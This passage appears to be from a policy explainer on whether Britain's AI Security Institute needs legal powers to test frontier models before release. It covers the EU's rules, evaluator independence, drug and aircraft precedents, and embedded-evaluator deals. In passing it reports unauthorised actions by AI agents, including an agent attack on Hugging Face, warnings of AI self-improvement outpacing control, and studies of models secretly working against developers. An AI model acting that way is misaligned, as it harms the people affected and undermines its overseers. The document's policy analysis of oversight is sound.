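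### The institute's letter to the prime minister

Burnham was responding partly to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a four-page letter from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. It is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. The passages quoted in press coverage contain no request for legal powers, but the rest of the letter might.

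The directors wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

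The letter includes a warning that signs of AI systems improving themselves may appear only after the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays Politico's account. Such self-improvement would probably happen inside a laboratory, before any product launch. A right of access that begins when a company puts a model on sale, as the EU's mostly does, could come too late for testers to see it.

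### Binding an American company from London

Parliament can pass a law that applies to companies abroad, but British authorities can enforce it only against people, money or business within their reach. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British court could act against its managers and premises before a launch. A court would find it much harder to seize a model that OpenAI or Anthropic kept on American computers.

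Both American companies already sell older products in Britain, which would give the government some influence over them. A law could require any company with British customers to submit its next model for testing, wherever it planned to launch first. That would avoid the gap in the EU's law, where the duty usually depends on that model reaching the European market. The government could fine a company that refused, or bar the new model from sale in Britain.

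A company with little business in Britain might ignore the fine. In 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan under the Online Safety Act, and 4chan refused to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more business in Britain, so they would probably respond differently. But they could still launch a model elsewhere first. The testers would then not have the model, and British customers would have to wait.

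American law could also make it impossible for a company to comply with a British demand for a model. If the US government repeated its June order and barred foreigners from using the model, a company that complied could break US export rules. An American company would almost certainly obey its own government. Britain could punish the company or keep the model off the British market, but neither would give the institute's testers access.

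The EU had a similar difficulty with Mythos, even though it is a much larger market. Because of US restrictions, ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, spent months in talks before testing the model, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, another AFP report. This did not test Article 92, because the Commission, not ENISA, holds that power and could not enforce it until August. But an EU official admitted that the same problem could arise again.

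## Whether legal rights should replace trust

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, called for a law letting the government's AI testing institute block releases that looked too unsafe and compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation. It compared voluntary testing to a system in which a drug company sets the standards for its own drug and no regulator can refuse approval. By July 2026 it wanted a dedicated regulator with such powers, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* (McCann, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, suggested in August that tougher rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer protected the public.

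### What a legal right would secure

A legal duty binds a company no matter who works at the institute. The American experience weakens this argument a little, because companies kept sharing models with CAISI through repeated changes of director without any such law. Policy changes have done more damage than staff changes, and a British law could not override an American export order. A House of Commons committee warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

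A law would also treat evaluators equally, whether or not they have personal ties to a laboratory. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on interviews with 16 people from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. It found that access often depended on an evaluator's relationship with the company, and that evaluators without one got less. Apparent closeness to a company did not guarantee access either. Many people in AI safety assumed that METR's ties to the laboratories gave it models before release, but the 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* pointed out that METR seemed to have had no special access since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023.

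The best reply is that the same duty burdens a small developer more than a large one. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees warned that compulsory evaluation must not be ruinously expensive. Another knew of a developer that did not deploy a model because it could not carry out a bias audit. Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, but they would then be treating companies differently again.

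Finally, under a law, a laboratory that refused access would face penalties as well as a government's annoyance. But penalties deter only if a government is willing to impose them, and a minister who wants a company's investment, or its software for public services, may prefer a quiet compromise. Enforcement is also expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested charging fees to the industry.

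### What compulsion could cost

Companies might supply only what the law required. One of the 2024 interviewees said that some companies wanted to help with everything, while others avoided evaluators because they didn't want "to give the appearance that we are helping with compliance". Another said companies were often reluctant to write down how they made testing decisions, for fear of liability. Companies would probably be more inclined to avoid evaluators and written records if the tester could also punish them.

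The EU's new rules provide a partial legal substitute for trust by letting the Commission ask for every level of access that a company gives its own employees. But an official can demand files and logins more easily than an engineer's hunch about where a model is weak. A voluntary system, however, doesn't guarantee any access.

Early warnings are also at risk. An engineer who tells a tester, as a favour, that a launch has moved forward by two weeks might not do the same for an investigator. But a law could require formal notice of a coming model, which would replace the most important of these favours. Legal power also does not always end informal cooperation. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that drug companies work with regulators on how to measure whether a medicine succeeds in trials, even though the regulators ultimately decide whether it can be sold.

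Rules may also lag behind the models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), both companies and outside evaluators admit the science of evaluation is far from good enough. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents, and called the situation "a mess". A statute that listed particular tests would soon be out of date, which is a good reason to put the right of access in law and let testers choose the tests. However, Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Lawfare podcast that companies and academics "would love regulators to tell them" which evaluations they need.

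A company could also respond to a national law by launching later in that country. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that Britain, with nearly 70 million people, could make pre-release access a condition of doing business there, though it preferred that Britain act together with America and the EU. A delay would cost most companies sales, but a company that offers a model only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, has few British sales to lose. Britain therefore has the least leverage over the restricted models that its government testers most need to see.

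### How dependence on access can bend a test

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to favour the interests of the firms it oversees. It can happen without a bribe or even a friendship. A tester who will soon ask a company for its next model has a reason to skip a test that might embarrass the company, describe a bad result gently, or leave the result out of the published report. A legal right to the next model would remove much of that reason.

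The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* accuses evaluators of being subordinate to AI companies and, in practice, helping with their public relations. One objection raised in the discussion is that any law constraining AI companies will need people able to enforce it. On that view, even evaluators who are too compliant today are building skills that a future regulator could use.

The most direct evidence of such pressure concerns evaluators outside government. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, another version without its guardrails, and the model's unedited written reasoning, all under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) stated at the top of its results that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve them before publication.

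METR and Redwood Research later investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Their planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the two groups adjusted the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that no other cut was important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

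This is an unusually frank admission that the fear of losing access affects what evaluators publish. Government testers may not behave the same way, because taxpayers pay most of their costs and a company that snubs them may suffer for it in other dealings with the state. Still, Irving told TIME that the British institute also worried about keeping the laboratories' goodwill.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's research is broader, but it records opinions. Interviewees described access that depended on relationships, and one warned that this could compromise an evaluator's independence. An independent evaluator thought current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. The interviews took place in early 2024 and covered many kinds of evaluators, so they can't show whether the British government's AI institute softened a particular report.

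The institute has published findings that companies would not have wanted published. The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini. In August 2026 the institute described unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI responded publicly that testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards on purpose, so such tests do not show how its products ordinarily behave. OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later.

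These cases are evidence against strong capture, but weaker evidence against mild capture, because the institute chooses which findings to publish. Many of the published findings also help the company, which can fix the fault and announce that it has. A harder test of independence would be whether the institute publicly recommends that a company delay a profitable launch, and it is not known to have done so. Its founding document put release decisions outside its responsibilities.

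Shared backgrounds can affect a tester's judgement even if access is guaranteed. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that when he left DeepMind he believed most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". He thought company safety teams work within a fairly narrow set of approaches, partly because of "a dose of groupthink". He was writing about research strategy and did not suggest that former employees go easy on old colleagues. But people who learned the subject at the same few companies may overlook the same dangers.

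People with other experience could correct for this. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that what counts as a risk depends on who designs the test, and found that people likely to be harmed by AI rarely help design tests. Independent evaluators reported that their clients had never asked them to involve such people. A law on access would not solve this problem, because it would not change whom an institute hires.

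### What legal power achieved with medicines and aircraft

Medicine approval and aircraft certification both rest on powers that the AI institutes lack. The best-known success of such a power is the American decision on thalidomide. In September 1960 a company applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell this sedative, which was already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the doctor and pharmacologist who reviewed the application, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. The company could not legally sell the drug while her objections stood. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The drug had harmed thousands of children, most of them outside the United States.

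The law gave Kelsey time to examine the evidence, but she had to notice for herself that it was poor. Part of her case came from a doctor's letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients. The law also had a gap that let the company give the drug to more than a thousand American doctors as an experiment, and some children were harmed as a result. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for models that a company is still testing.

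Boeing's 737 MAX is the clearest case of legal authority failing to secure disclosure. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States, and the agency had full authority to question Boeing about the design. It had also authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work for it. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional committee concluded that Boeing had concealed crucial information about the software from the agency. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency's evaluators.

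After the crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration was able to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and did so for 20 months. A strong law would give AI institutes similar power. Before the crashes, though, the agency's legal right to information had not helped much, because its staff did not know what to ask for and depended on Boeing's employees to tell them. Former laboratory employees could help an institute avoid that problem, provided they no longer answer to the laboratory.

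Safety is also easier to define for aircraft than for general-purpose AI models. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees pointed out that aviation authorities certify a particular type of aircraft, so they can define safety for that type. Another saw aviation's hazards as more specific and easier to identify. A general-purpose model can write poems, code or instructions for a laboratory experiment, and no regulator could check every use. Legal authority would give testers access to the model, but they would still have to decide which of its possible failures matter.

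### Designs between goodwill and compulsion

A law could set a minimum and leave the rest to negotiation. A company might have to notify the institute of a coming model, supply the customer version and a reduced-safeguard version, and allow a fixed number of weeks for testing. Weekly meetings and access to internal documents would stay voluntary. Companies might treat the minimum as the standard, but a power to demand more access after a worrying result would give them a reason to offer more earlier. Of the intermediate designs, this one keeps the most of what the voluntary system does well.

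Secondments would bring current knowledge into an institute. But an employee on loan expects to return to the company and may hesitate to embarrass a future manager. A waiting period of perhaps a year could keep the employee away from the home company's models, but that is when the employee knows them best. Companies worry that outsiders will carry secrets to a competitor. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside more than one laboratory at a time. Because the field is so small, strict rules of both kinds could leave an institute short of qualified people.

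It is easier to attach the terms of access to offices, as the American agreements already do. This works well when people resign but badly when policy changes. The University of Surrey has publicised a paper proposing that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another rather than rely on commercial contracts. An agreement between London and Washington would have addressed Britain's difficulty in September more directly than a British statute. But it is unclear why the United States would sign one without a national security exception, which would probably cover the most capable models.

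Independent auditors would reduce the burden on governments. Registered firms, overseen by the Financial Reporting Council, already audit the accounts of British public companies every year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar system for some AI evaluation, in which the British institute would help write the requirements and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. An accredited auditor with several clients would risk less by offending one of them.

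But auditors can also depend on the laboratories they audit. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If the laboratory pays and can choose another auditor next year, the auditor has much the same reason to be lenient as a tester who needs access to the next model. Paying auditors from an industry levy distributed by a public body would weaken that dependence.

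### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. These evaluators could watch a model being trained, talk to staff and examine decisions that a test of the finished model would not reveal. Amodei wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

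Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were both negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Anthropic said the reported account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they established a working relationship.

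Under that policy, an evaluator must gain the company's trust to get editorial freedom. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for stricter conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory. In October Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report, and was discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money. How far any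 of this has progressed since then is not publicly known.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. The table gives the main terms as described in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

| Evaluator | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
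| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer study intended for 2027; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

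These agreements give outsiders much more than chat access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators may receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each study needs. But the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. thezvi observed that evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal messages, and that none of the four would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

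Mother Jones added in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI would often approve the evaluation teams' members and choose which staff they could speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral critic, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's study is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

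A dispute in October may have made those conversations more guarded. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the researchers have an interest in their own account. The informal trust described in earlier sections depends on employees who feel free to talk, and a legal right to a model would not by itself protect them. A law could separately protect staff who speak to authorised evaluators.

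Both companies made these promises voluntarily and can still narrow them. In early December OpenAI's four assessments were at most a few weeks old. Neither company has named a government institute among its embedded evaluators, so private groups may soon have the closest view of a frontier laboratory.

### What the White House accord gives government testers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, gives government testers no new access. President Trump signed the one-page document with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee these measures.

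The outside evaluator assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This audit of the company's precautions need not include new tests of what a model can do, which are the institutes' main work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a common method of testing. A company could invite CAISI to do the audit or hire a consultancy instead.

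The accord could even reduce the institutes' influence, because a company that already has a private evaluator may tell a government that another test would duplicate the work. OpenAI presented its November agreements as partly fulfilling the accord, although none of the four groups is a public body. The accord did add some pressure on companies that had been slow to accept outside scrutiny. Meta, which the administration had pressed earlier in the year to submit its models for testing, signed it.

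Government testing continues under separate arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation after the voluntary testing scheme that Trump ordered in June. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

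The signatories wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified the steps unchanged, companies would have a legal duty to hire an evaluator, but CAISI would still have to ask for the model.
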